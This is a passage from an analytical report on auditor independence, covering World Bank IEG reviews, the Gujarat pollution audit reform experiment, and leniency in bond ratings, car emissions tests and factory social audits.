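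Staff pass 17 of the 20 projects, or 85 percent, and IEG passes 14, or 70 percent, so the net disconnect is 15 percentage points. IEG changed the verdict on five projects, a quarter of the total, but its one upgrade cancels out one of the four downgrades. The measure also doesn't count a rating cut from 5 to 4, since the project passes either way.

A small disconnect can mean that staff report honestly, that they guess IEG's ratings and rate their projects to match, or that staff and IEG both believe the same false figure. Suppose inspectors visited the 14 projects that IEG passed and found that three had never delivered what their completion reports described. The true success rate would be 55 percent, but the disconnect would still be 15 points.

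The success rates that the Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) publishes are based only on its own ratings, so they don't show how generously staff rated the same projects. IEG's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2020* (2020) reports that the share of projects rated 4 or higher fell from 71 percent in fiscal 2009 to 63 percent in 2013, then rose to 81 percent in 2018 before slipping to 79 percent in 2019. Part of the rise may reflect better records. IEG can mark a project down for lack of evidence, and the share of projects whose monitoring it rated substantial or better grew from 31 to 51 percent over the same ten years.

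### Why a desk review seldom corrects the facts

In its manual, IEG describes the desk review as a check on the Bank's self-assessment and does not call it an independent evaluation of the project. Reviewers are "not expected to go beyond these documents to look for additional evidence".

The reviewer's interview with the project leader adds little independent evidence. Under guidelines from the Independent Evaluation Group (2024), it lasts between 30 minutes and an hour, the project leader should get the questions in advance, and the two may not discuss ratings. If the reviewer needs more evidence, the project team supplies it. The senior evaluator who challenges the draft works from the same file. Several people therefore examine the reasoning, but none of them is required to inspect the project itself.

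A desk review is still good at catching some errors that show up on paper. A reviewer can notice that the completion report counts kilometres of road built when the objective was to cut travel times, that a rise in school enrolment began before the project did, or that an economic return depends on implausible traffic forecasts. But if a contractor left out a third of the rock and the borrower's records show the full amount, the completion report will be wrong but internally consistent, and so will the review. The village reports that Olken's engineers checked with shovels were always internally consistent too.

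Most downgrades seem to be at least partly about the evidence. *Behind the Mirror* (2016), a study of the whole self-assessment system by the Independent Evaluation Group (IEG), includes a sample of 105 downgraded projects. Weak or missing evidence was a factor in 70 percent of the downgrades. Such a project may have gone well without anyone collecting the data to prove it. Someone deciding whether to repeat it needs to read IEG's explanation, because the rating alone doesn't show whether the project failed or was just poorly documented.

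The monitoring data that reviewers depend on is often poor. IEG rated monitoring below "substantial" for about half of the projects that closed in fiscal 2019. Reviewers can penalise a team for poor monitoring, but they can't go back and collect the missing data.

### The end of routine field assessments

IEG used to visit some projects after the desk review and write a Project Performance Assessment Report. *The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group* (2017), by the Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the Bank and the International Monetary Fund, reported that these assessments covered about one-fifth of the portfolio. IEG completed 33 of them on World Bank projects in fiscal 2022 and six in fiscal 2025. It discontinued them in fiscal 2026 after an internal review of whether IEG's products were useful and distinct.

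IEG replaced them with "cluster evaluations", in which evaluators visit several similar projects to find out why they worked or didn't. It planned two for fiscal 2026, one on loans that countries can draw on after a disaster and one on climate investments. The Bank may well learn more from these than from a report on a single project. But IEG chooses the topics for their strategic interest, so the visits can't show how often desk reviews in general are wrong, which would take a back-check on a random sample.

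The sample would not have to be large. Suppose a visit would expose a serious factual error in one of every ten desk reviews. If the Bank visited six projects at random, it would have a 53 percent chance of finding no such errors (0.9 to the power of 6) and might wrongly conclude that its reviews were sound. With 33 visits, the number in fiscal 2022, that chance falls to 3 percent.

The visits would need careful interpretation because, under IEG's manual, evaluators rate efficacy as of the day of the evaluation. If a flood destroys a sound bridge two years after the project closes, the field rating should be lower than the desk rating even if the completion report was entirely accurate. To check the accuracy of completion reports, inspectors would have to record separately what the project had delivered by closing and what happened to it afterwards.

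### Sampling at the International Finance Corporation

At the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's arm for investing in private companies, staff assess only about 40 percent of mature investments, typically five years after approval. IEG chooses the sample at random, so IFC can't put forward only its successes. IFC staff usually visit the company before writing their report. IEG then reviews the report, usually without visiting the company. It does not publish the individual reviews because they contain companies' confidential information.

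The share of these investments that IEG rated mostly successful or better fell from 75 percent in 2008 to 40 percent in 2017, and was 43 percent in 2018. IEG attributed the decline to riskier markets and to poor work within IFC, including a focus on the volume of business over results. IEG rates World Bank projects on a different scale, so these percentages do not show that IFC's investments did worse than the Bank's loans.

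From fiscal 2014, IFC's management proposed shorter assessments and greater reliance on data that its clients already collected, partly to save money. IEG and some members of the Board's evaluation committee feared that IFC would choose successful investments to assess, and IFC did not carry out all of the changes. The current plan is to assess every mature investment, which would raise IEG's reviews from about 80 a year to about 300 by fiscal 2028. This would end the worry about selection, but the new reports will draw heavily on ratings that IFC's own systems already hold. IEG has asked for $1 million towards an estimated $3 million in extra costs and hopes to find the rest through cheaper reviews and other savings. Each investment may therefore get less scrutiny.

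### How staff respond to the ratings

For *Behind the Mirror*, IEG interviewed 110 managers and staff across the World Bank Group and held focus groups and workshops. Many said they feared the consequences of a bad rating. Some described leaving out awkward issues or choosing evidence to support the rating they wanted. One employee said project leaders "have to be very careful about the wording they use".

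Managers watched the disconnect because the Bank tracked and reported it. They pressed teams to reach at least the lowest passing grade, but to avoid downgrades they sometimes advised authors to rate a project lower than the team thought it deserved. In the example of the 20 projects, staff could reduce the net disconnect to zero by rating only 14 of them 4 or higher. That would make the completion reports look more honest without adding any information about the projects.

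There is some evidence that reports are worse without a review. IEG did not check the Bank's assessments of its own research and advisory work, and Bank staff rated 92 percent of these activities as having satisfactorily achieved their objectives. IEG considers some of these ratings unrealistically high, and the reports were also more likely to be late. The 92 percent can't be compared directly with success rates for loans, because advice is a different product from a road or a school. Still, high ratings and late reports are what one would expect when nobody outside the team reads the reports critically.

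All of this comes from interviews that IEG conducted about a system in which IEG itself assigns the ratings. Some interviewees may have criticized the system out of resentment, and others may have held back criticism out of politeness. IEG acknowledged that it had helped design and run the system and shared responsibility for its faults.

### Whether disputes over ratings crowd out learning

Completion reports are supposed to help the next team do better, but many of the Bank's staff complain that people defending a rating do not write candidly about their mistakes. IEG largely accepts this complaint. In a survey that IEG cites, 23 percent of project leaders said they made substantial use of completion reports when preparing new projects, compared with 50 percent for documents produced by their clients. About half of the people interviewed had learned something from the self-assessment process,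 but the lessons seldom reached anyone other than the report's author. When the author is a consultant, the Bank loses those lessons once the consultant leaves.

An external panel that reviewed IEG in 2015 called the system "broken" and found that learning was neglected and accountability was mechanical. Staff thought more highly of the Bank's impact evaluations, which measure what a programme changed, often by comparison with similar people or places that did not take part. Teams commission these voluntarily because they want to know the results. Most people who spoke to IEG opposed making these evaluations compulsory, fearing that they would become another form to fill in.

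Ratings probably discourage candour, but dropping them would not necessarily make reports more candid. The Bank's unreviewed assessments of its advice received no rating from the Independent Evaluation Group (IEG), yet IEG still considered them too rosy. Separating accountability from learning looks more promising. A bank can keep a short, standard check for accountability and let teams discuss what went wrong in meetings that nobody grades. *Behind the Mirror* recommends more voluntary evaluations, and IEG's *Self-Evaluation and Learning* suggests that managers pay less attention to outcome ratings and to the disconnect between the Bank's ratings and IEG's.

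IEG and the Bank's management have since designed a more modest reform. For ordinary investment projects, a new template for completion reports fills in some sections automatically from existing documents, and IEG's reviewers will write their comments directly into the same file. IEG had piloted the format and scheduled its launch for 2026. The change should save time and reduce repetition, but it does not give reviewers any new source of evidence about the project.

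### How independent IEG is

A project team can't choose or reject its IEG reviewer or withhold the fee, so the reviewer does not risk losing a client by reporting a fault. However, a reviewer who hopes for a job elsewhere in the Bank could still hurt their chances by reporting one.

The institutions that IEG assesses also fund it. For fiscal 2027 IEG requested $50 million, of which the World Bank would provide 78 percent, IFC 20 percent and the Group's insurance arm 2 percent. Submitting the request to committees of the Board protects IEG from a manager angry about a particular rating, but pressure on the whole office is harder to rule out. IEG's share of the Group's administrative budget fell from 1.01 percent in fiscal 2018 to 0.91 percent in 2026, while the number of reports to check grew. In its budget request, IEG presents the decline as a sign of thrift, and nothing there suggests that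 anyone cut the budget as a punishment.

IEG reports to the Board, but it is still not an outsider. The Board approved the loans, and its members represent governments that lend to the Bank's funds or borrow from them. IEG also agreed the rating criteria with the Bank's operations policy unit. Two of the three external advisers on IEG's 2020 performance report were retired World Bank staff. People who know the Bank well are better at spotting a weak excuse, but they may also share its assumptions about what counts as a reasonable result.

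IEG has nevertheless published findings that embarrassed its own institution, including the figures on IFC. Of DeAngelo's two factors, the chance that IEG will report a fault it has found appears to be fairly high. The chance that it will find one is lower, because it depends on project teams for most of its evidence and seldom visits project sites. A larger travel budget and a random sample of sites would improve this more than greater independence from the Bank, which would make little difference.

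IEG also cannot make the Bank act. Management must respond to the recommendations in IEG's larger evaluations but does not have to adopt them. Devex's *World Bank failing to follow watchdog advice, says IEG report* describes a case in which IEG told the Board that managers had failed to act on most of its advice.

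## Taking the choice and payment of auditors away from the firms they audit

World Bank reviewers do not lose a client when they give a project a low rating, but they seldom see the project. Environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, by contrast, visited factories to measure their pollution, but the factory's owner decided whether to hire them again. In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, to take that decision away from about half the factories in a large sample. They then had other engineers repeat some of the measurements to see which auditors had reported truthfully.

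### How factories bought their audits

The audits grew out of a 1995 lawsuit in which farmers sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie, the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, is a grant-maker that helped fund the experiment.) The Gujarat High Court ordered highly polluting plants to undergo a yearly audit, on top of the board's own inspections. A team from a private audit firm spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons. It sampled the wastewater and the gases in the boiler chimney, and sent its report to both the plant and the board.

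The rules looked strict. Each four-member team needed degrees in relevant subjects, had to renew its certificate every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed a false report could lose its licence, and a plant that filed no report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors and plant managers told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed their payments reported an average of about 24,000 rupees. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the visits, samples and laboratory tests for a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, should cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

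The board thought the reports too inaccurate to act on and gave them only a cursory review. Manufacturers asked the High Court to abolish the scheme, complaining that the board never used the results. The court refused in 2010. According to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School, it ordered the board to make sure the data did not "collect dust in the archives of the office".

### The four parts of the reform

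The experiment covered all 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that the researchers judged subject to this kind of audit. They randomly assigned 233 to a four-part reform and left the other 240 under the old system.

Plants under the reform could no longer choose their auditors. The researchers invited every certified audit firm to take part, got more offers than they needed, and assigned firms to plants at random.

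Plants also stopped paying their auditors, who instead received a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant from a central pool that the researchers had raised. This was enough to cover the cost of the work and leave a small profit.

Engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same spots without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew how likely a back-check was. If each visit had an independent 20 percent chance of a back-check, an auditor who invented the results of ten visits would have had only an 11 percent chance of avoiding back-checks on all ten (0.8 to the power of 10).

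In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. They scored each auditor on the average difference between its readings and the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. The formula averaged errors with their signs, so readings that were too high could cancel out readings that were too low, and auditors were rewarded more for being unbiased than for being precise.

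In the earlier inequality, assignment and central payment reduced the auditor's chance of losing a client for reporting a fault, and back-checks raised the chance of discovery. The reform did not change the report's format or who received it.

### Eight pollutants, measured twice

The main comparison used eight pollutants. The three air pollutants were sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and suspended particles. The five measures of water pollution were dissolved solids, suspended solids, ammoniacal nitrogen, and two indicators of how much oxygen the waste would use up in a river.

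Back-checks under the reform could measure only the accuracy of auditors working under it. The researchers therefore had the same colleges back-check plants under the old system, after the last audit visits of the second year. The auditors of these plants had no warning, and the results affected neither their pay nor their standing with the board. The researchers gave priority to plants whose auditors also worked under the reform, so the selection was not entirely random.

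Auditors arranged their visits in advance, while the back-checkers arrived unannounced. If a plant ran its filters only for the auditor's visit, even an honest auditor would record a cleaner reading than the back-checkers. This may explain some of the gap between the two sets of readings, but it can't easily explain a difference between the two groups of plants, because both knew when the auditor was coming.

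### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for suspended particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported readings between 75 and 100 percent of that limit for 73 percent of plants, but the back-checks found only 19 percent of plants in that range. Auditors reported 7 percent of plants over the limit, while the back-checks found 59 percent.

The back-checks did not show the cluster of readings just under the limit that auditors had reported. They would have shown it if plants had cleaned up only as much as the law required, or if the government had set the limit at a level that most plants already met. Auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the back-checkers found. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure slightly below the limit was cheaper than taking a proper sample, even when the plant was clean. This looks more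 like making up readings than like the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues described among accountants.

Under the reform, auditors put 39 percent of plants in the narrow band, while back-checks put 14 percent there, so some auditors were evidently still skewing their results.

Across all eight pollutants, auditors under the old system reported that 84.5 percent of readings were within the limit, but back-checks found that only 55.7 percent were. The researchers used the difference, 28.8 percentage points, to measure false passes. Under the reform, the difference was 5.4 points, which is 81 percent lower.

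About 30 percent of plants in each group filed no report in a given year. The reform did not noticeably change that share, and the main result held after adjusting for the kinds of plants that failed to file. But there are signs that especially dirty plants avoided filing under the old system. People who rely on a set of audit reports should therefore check which organisations are missing from it.

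### What a pass was worth

Someone reading a single report wants to know how likely it is that a reading marked as a pass really was within the limit. This depends on three quantities:

P(compliant | pass) = s·c / (s·c + f·(1 − c))

Here c is the share of readings truly within the limit. The auditor passes a share s of those readings and a share f of violations. The fraction is true passes divided by all passes.

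Duflo and colleagues do not report s, so it has to be assumed. Suppose first that auditors passed every reading that deserved it, so that s is 1. Under the old system the false passes were then 28.8 percent of all readings, out of the 44.3 percent that were violations, and f was 0.288 / 0.443 = 0.65. Auditors were passing about two violations in three. The chance that a pass was genuine was

0.557 / (0.557 + 0.65 × 0.443) = 0.66

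The same steps for the reformed system give a very different answer.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings truly within the limit (c) | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings the auditors passed | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Violations the auditors passed (f), if s = 1 | 65% | 14% |
| Chance that a pass was genuine, if s = 1 | 66% | 92% |
| Chance that a pass was genuine, if s = 0.9 | 59% | 83% |

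Without an audit, someone who knew the area could have guessed that a reading had a 56 percent chance of being within the limit. A pass under the old system raised this to 66 percent at best, a small gain for an audit that took a day in each of three seasons. Most of the later improvement came from more accurate auditing rather than cleaner plants. If the share of readings within the limit (c) had stayed at 55.7 percent and only the false-pass rate (f) had fallen, a reading that passed would still have had a 90 percent chance of being within the limit.

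Honest auditors may also fail some readings that a back-check ten days later finds acceptable, because emissions vary from day to day. So s may have been lower under the reform than before. But it would have had to drop to about 0.72, with auditors failing more than a quarter of the good readings, before a pass under the reform was worth only 66 percent, the most a pass was worth under the old system.

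The old reports gave false reassurance about suspended particles. Auditors passed 93 percent of plants, but only 41 percent of back-checks were within the limit. At most 41/93, or 44 percent, of those passes can have been correct, whatever the value of s.

How far a pass can be trusted also depends on how common violations are. In a hypothetical district where only 20 percent of readings are within the limit, with s at 1, a pass from an old-style auditor would be genuine 28 percent of the time and a pass from a reformed one 64 percent. Where most plants are breaking the law, even a fairly good auditor's pass leaves a lot of doubt. All these percentages are for single readings, and a plant with about seven readings can be within the limit on six of them and far over it on the other.

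### The same auditors under both systems

The improvement may have come from better auditors joining the reform. Duflo and colleagues could test this because nine of the 42 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time in the first year, and 15 of 34 did in the second.

Over the two years, auditors under the old system passed 83 percent of readings, and the share under the reform was 15 percentage points lower. The gap was slightly larger, at 18 points, when the researchers compared each audit firm's readings under the two systems, which suggests that it did not arise because more honest or more skilful firms joined the reform. Audit firms also reported higher pollution at the plants they audited under the reform than at those they audited under the old system. For one measure of oxygen demand, the difference was equivalent to about 27 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit was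 30.

These firms reported differently depending on who had hired them and who might check, which points to incentives more than to competence or character. A firm that didn't know how to measure sulphur dioxide, or that lied by habit, should have misreported at every plant. The auditors are also unlikely to have behaved better simply because they knew they were in a study or because higher fees had made them more comfortable, since both would have affected their work everywhere.

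This comparison is limited because an audit firm may employ several teams and could have sent its best one to the plants where it expected a back-check. When the researchers used the gap between each audit reading and its back-check, which allows for real differences in pollution, the within-firm estimate was still positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

Incentives also affect whether auditors take measurements in the first place. An auditor paid 24,000 rupees might never have taken the sample, and so had no violation to conceal. The reform may have worked partly by paying for measurements that auditors had previously skipped. In DeAngelo's terms, it could have raised both the chance of finding a fault and the chance of reporting it, and the data do not separate the two effects.

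### Which part of the reform did the work

Every reformed plant got the first three changes together, because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the 81 percent fall in false passes came from ending payment by the client. It supports copying the whole package, for AI evaluations or anything else, much more strongly than copying any one part.

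Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If plants could still choose among auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with a central pool and back-checks. If an outside body assigned the auditor but the fee didn't cover the laboratory, the auditor still couldn't afford to test properly. And if the fee rose but nobody checked the results, the auditor could keep the extra money or share it with the plant. The higher fee alone gave the average auditor no reason to start measuring, because the reform raised the average fee by about 21,000 rupees, while the researchers estimate that doing the work properly added about 26,000 to an auditor's costs.

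Pay for accuracy was the only part of the reform that started later, so the timing gives some evidence of its separate effect. During the first year, the pollution levels that reformed auditors reported fell from season to season. They jumped at the start of the second year, when the new pay began, while reports under the old system stayed flat. After allowing for the trends in both groups, Duflo and colleagues estimate the jump at 0.26 standard deviations of the back-check readings. The obvious interpretation is that some auditors were still under-reporting in the first year, despite assignment, fixed fees and back-checks, and that paying for accuracy reduced this.

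But the researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonus, and other things changed that January. They assigned auditors to plants afresh and showed each auditor how the formula scored its readings from the first year. An auditor who learned that somebody was comparing the numbers might have become more careful even without a bonus. Duflo and colleagues attribute the downward drift within each year to plants cleaning up, but auditors who grew friendlier with a plant over three visits would have produced a similar pattern.

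There is also tentative evidence that back-checks alone improve accuracy. Late in the experiment, the colleges began back-checking plants under the old system. Audit firms that had just had a plant back-checked became more accurate at their other old-system plants, apparently because they realised those readings might be checked too.

### Cleaner water from the dirtiest plants

The researchers measured pollution again between April and July 2011, about six months after the last audit visits. They reached 408 plants, whether or not those plants had filed audits. To isolate the effect of the audit reform, they left out plants that were also receiving extra inspections in a separate experiment.

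Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Water pollution fell by 0.30, though this estimate is imprecise, and air pollution hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated overall reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. But they had reasons to think the high readings were real, such as those plants' long records of violations.

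However, the share of readings under the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Almost all of the reduction in pollution seems to have come from the most polluted fifth of readings, and many of the plants with those readings probably still exceeded the limit, but by somewhat less.

The board's penalties help explain why. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, the board warned of closure or ordered the plant's power cut off in fewer than 10 percent of its responses. For readings more than ten times the limit, the figure was over 70 percent. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit. The heavier penalties were a credible threat, since about a tenth of the plants that filed audits had been disconnected at least once in the year before the study.

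### More inspections without better targeting

A separate experiment tested whether the board could get the same result by sending its own inspectors more often. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants in Gujarat and required the board to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

In a 2014 draft, Duflo and colleagues reported that plants in the extra-inspection group were more than twice as likely as others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. But the board was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, with emissions five times the limit, so judging the programme by its activity would have overstated its success. Using data on 10,000 interactions between plants and the board, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the costs of regulation fell largely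 on these extreme polluters. An average inspection in the extra-inspection group imposed only about half the usual cost on the plant, because a random visit was less likely to reach an extreme polluter.

When the board chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be dirtiest. It might inspect these ten times a year, while it inspected half of all plants less than once a year. Using a statistical model of the board's behaviour, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections the board chose would reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also found that the board had poor information about plants, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

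The results of the two experiments are reasonably consistent. The board was willing to punish the worst polluters but did not always know which plants they were. Accurate audits could help the board identify them, and the worst polluters seem to have reacted to that prospect. Extra random visits mostly found smaller violations that the board was not going to punish severely. The comparison isn't exact, because the threefold figure comes from a model and not from a direct test.

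Random selection was still right for the back-checks, because their purpose was to measure how often auditors were wrong. A body that commissions audits may need a random sample to grade its auditors and a separate list of targets for enforcement.

### Costs and benefits of the reform

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, counting the extra work by auditors, the back-checks and the equipment that plants bought to reduce pollution. They put the benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300, for a net gain of $6,000. They call these figures tentative. The cost excludes the expense of running the new equipment, and the benefit is based on estimates of pollution damage that may not apply to Gujarat.

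The experiment also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period, back-checkers might start colluding with auditors, and someone would then have to check the back-checkers.

### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but any change needed the High Court's agreement because the court had created the audit scheme. The new rules took effect in January 2015. A press release from the research network J-PAL, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, announced that auditors would be assigned at random and have their work double-checked.

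3ie found that by 2019 the board had built random assignment and set fees into its online system, but nobody was back-checking readings on site. Officials reviewed the audit reports themselves, and several told 3ie that on-site checks were still in the "pipeline". None gave a reason, but 3ie suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain it.

The central pool may not have lasted either. Charotar University of Science and Technology's *Revenue generated from consultancy and corporate training during the last five years* includes letters in which the board assigned the university to audit several industrial plants in 2020–21 and told each plant to pay the auditor directly, under the 2015 order. A plant that doesn't pay faces legal action, and an auditor that overcharges can lose its recognition. These plants are probably in the most polluting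 category, which universities audit, rather than the kind in the experiment.

| Part of the reform | In the experiment | In Gujarat afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Random assignment | Random assignment |
| Fee | Flat fee from a central pool | Fee set by the board; in the 2020–21 letters, the plant pays |
| Back-checks | 20 percent of readings, on site | None on site as of 2019 |
| Pay for accuracy | In the second year | Not part of the approved changes |

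A plant that has to pay a set fee to an auditor it did not choose has much less leverage over the auditor. Still, some of the old relationship may persist. One company's order form describes the university's 2020–21 audit as a repeat of the previous year's order. If few universities qualify, a plant could get the same one twice by chance, but an auditor that expects to return has some reason to stay on good terms with the plant.

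The version Gujarat adopted has therefore never been tested as the original was. The closest thing to a test is a review by the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), India's national audit office, of 26 audit reports from 2017–18 and 2018–19. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, describes mismatches between the auditors' air samples and data from the board's own inspections and from continuous monitors, but does not establish which figures were right. The board had not challenged auditors over missing data on total emissions, and the public could not see the audit reports. The state government had also abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts in 2018, so a programme of back-checks was unlikely.

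Odisha and Andhra Pradesh held consultations on Gujarat's approach but did not adopt it, and as of 2019 both still let plants certify their own compliance. India's national government has since introduced Environment Audit Rules, which took effect on 29 August 2025 (Down To Earth, *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*). The rules provide for registered auditors to be assigned at random (Policy Circle, *Environment Audit Rules 2025*) and leave the existing regulators' monitoring in place.

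## Evidence from other markets where the audited party pays

Random assignment, central payment and back-checks reduced false passes in Gujarat by 81 percent. But that was one scheme in one Indian state, with fees so low that some auditors probably never took their samples. Researchers have also looked for leniency in bond ratings, car emissions tests, factory labour audits, carbon credits and company accounts, where the audited party pays at least some of the time. None of these studies both assigned auditors at random and measured the same thing twice, so the size of their results is hard to compare with Gujarat's, though the direction is easier.

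### Bond ratings after Standard and Poor's began charging issuers

A company that borrows by selling bonds wants a high credit rating, because investors accept less interest on a bond they consider safe. Rating agencies used to charge the investors who read the ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. During the four years when only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the same bond a higher rating than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A stronger economy can't easily explain this, because it should have raised both agencies' ratings.

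S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. This lowered the issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, saving it $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Jiang and colleagues found that S&P raised its ratings only where its conflict of interest was greatest, on bonds that were expected to bring in larger fees or came from less creditworthy issuers.

The study compared ratings with those from Moody's, which charged issuers the whole time, so it did not measure whether the ratings were right. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) tested ratings against defaults and found that agencies became more accurate and timely predictors of default after they began charging issuers, relative to agencies that investors paid. Perhaps issuers share more information with an agency they have hired. The two findings could both be true, because an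 agency can rate bonds slightly too high on average and still get better at telling safe bonds from risky ones.

Charging investors creates a different bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings leaned towards the position their investor client held. The bias was weaker when the rated company had sophisticated investors who might scrutinise the rating. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop among agencies for the highest rating and that agencies inflate ratings to win the business, but argues that banning issuer payment would not by itself make ratings accurate.

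### Car owners who can drive to the next garage

Car owners in New York State must have their cars tested for emissions, and they choose and pay a private garage licensed by the state. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests, carried out at 11,423 garages and other stations between 2007 and 2010.

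Since garages can't compete on price, they compete on service, and what customers want most is a pass. The test fee is a small part of the income a garage risks by failing a car. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost over $2,200 a year, and garages typically keep about half of such revenue as gross profit. Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. They could also take the failed car straight to another garage. Accounting researchers call this "audit shopping", which means looking for an auditor who will give the desired result.

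A mechanic can cheat by erasing the fault codes stored in the car's computer just before the test. This also resets several "readiness indicators", which show whether the computer has had enough driving time to detect faults. A car fails if too many indicators are unset. The rules allow two unset indicators on cars from model years 1996 to 2000, but only one on newer cars, so older cars are easier to pass fraudulently.

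Bennett and colleagues inferred leniency from pass rates, without any retesting of the cars, after adjusting for mileage, make and model, model year, year of test and neighbourhood. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars fail, so each additional rival meant that roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times this effect.

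A difference that small could have an innocent explanation. Garages that are close together might learn from one another how to fix cars, for example. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at cases where cheating would be pointless or difficult:

- Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of city governments and utilities, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
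- For cars from 2001 onwards, which are harder to pass fraudulently, rivals made almost no difference. For older cars, each rival added 0.25 points to the pass rate.
- For luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch garages, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

This pattern fits cheating to keep customers much better than it fits learning. Competition also seems to have made strict garages rarer. Of the garages without a nearby rival, 10.9 percent were among the strictest tenth in the state, compared with 9.1 percent of garages that had one.

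New garages reacted about four times as strongly to each rival as established ones did. About three-quarters of new garages stopped testing within two years, so they needed customers quickly. This is consistent with DeAngelo's argument that an auditor with few clients has less to lose. But new garages without a rival nearby were stricter than established ones, so inexperience or low standards alone can't explain their leniency elsewhere.

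These estimates capture only the leniency that increases with competition, so they would miss any cheating that was equally common everywhere. For estimates of total cheating, Bennett and colleagues cite studies from California, Mexico and New York, which estimated that 20 to 50 percent of cars that should fail a test receive a fraudulent pass. Those studies covered an older tailpipe test that is easier to manipulate. Even so, the range is below the rough estimate of 65 percent for Gujarat's old system.

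In 2010 New York State carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of garages, including at least one at every garage. Together with customer complaints, these led it to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109, or about one penalty for every 40 audits. Losing a licence is a severe penalty, but most garages could reasonably expect to keep theirs.

### Factory audits paid for by the factory or by the brand

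Many clothing, electronics and toy brands require their suppliers to follow a code of conduct on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire exits. The brands hire private "social auditors" to inspect the factories. The audit may be paid for by the brand, the factory or the factory's sales agent.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009, using records that one of the world's largest social auditing companies provided on condition of anonymity. They compared different audits of the same factory, so lasting differences in safety between factories could not distort the result. Auditors reported 8 percent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit, which is a drop from the average of 6.5 violations per audit to about 6.

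This study comes closer than the Gujarat evidence to isolating the effect of payment. The same auditing company did the audits regardless of who paid, and the brand nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. The modest effect suggests that payment does less harm when the audited party has no control over the appointment. But the study examined other influences on auditors and included the payer only as a control variable, and brands did not choose who would pay at random. Short and colleagues concluded from interviews that this choice did not depend on how many violations a factory had.

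The study also counts the violations that auditors reported, which may differ greatly from those that existed. If auditors overlooked half of all violations regardless of who paid them, the comparison would not show it. In 2012, social auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected labour standard. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits.

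Audit teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4 percent fewer violations, even after adjusting for the number of earlier audits. Returning auditors may have become friendly with the managers, or they may just have looked in the same places as last time. A new person should help in either case, which supports rotating the people who carry out an audit, even if the audit firm stays the same. Some rules require changing the firm as well. Every six years, companies in California must change the firm that verifies their greenhouse gas emissions.

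Better-trained auditors reported more violations. A team whose most highly trained member had taken nine of the auditing company's courses reported about one more violation than a team where that member had taken two, a bigger difference than the one associated with who paid. All-female and mixed teams also reported 6 to 7 percent more violations than all-male teams. Managers at brands told Short and colleagues that they chose audit firms carefully but mostly let those firms decide whom to send. A brand that pays for its own audits to avoid bias could easily lose the benefit by accepting a poorly trained team.

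### Carbon credits that auditors approved

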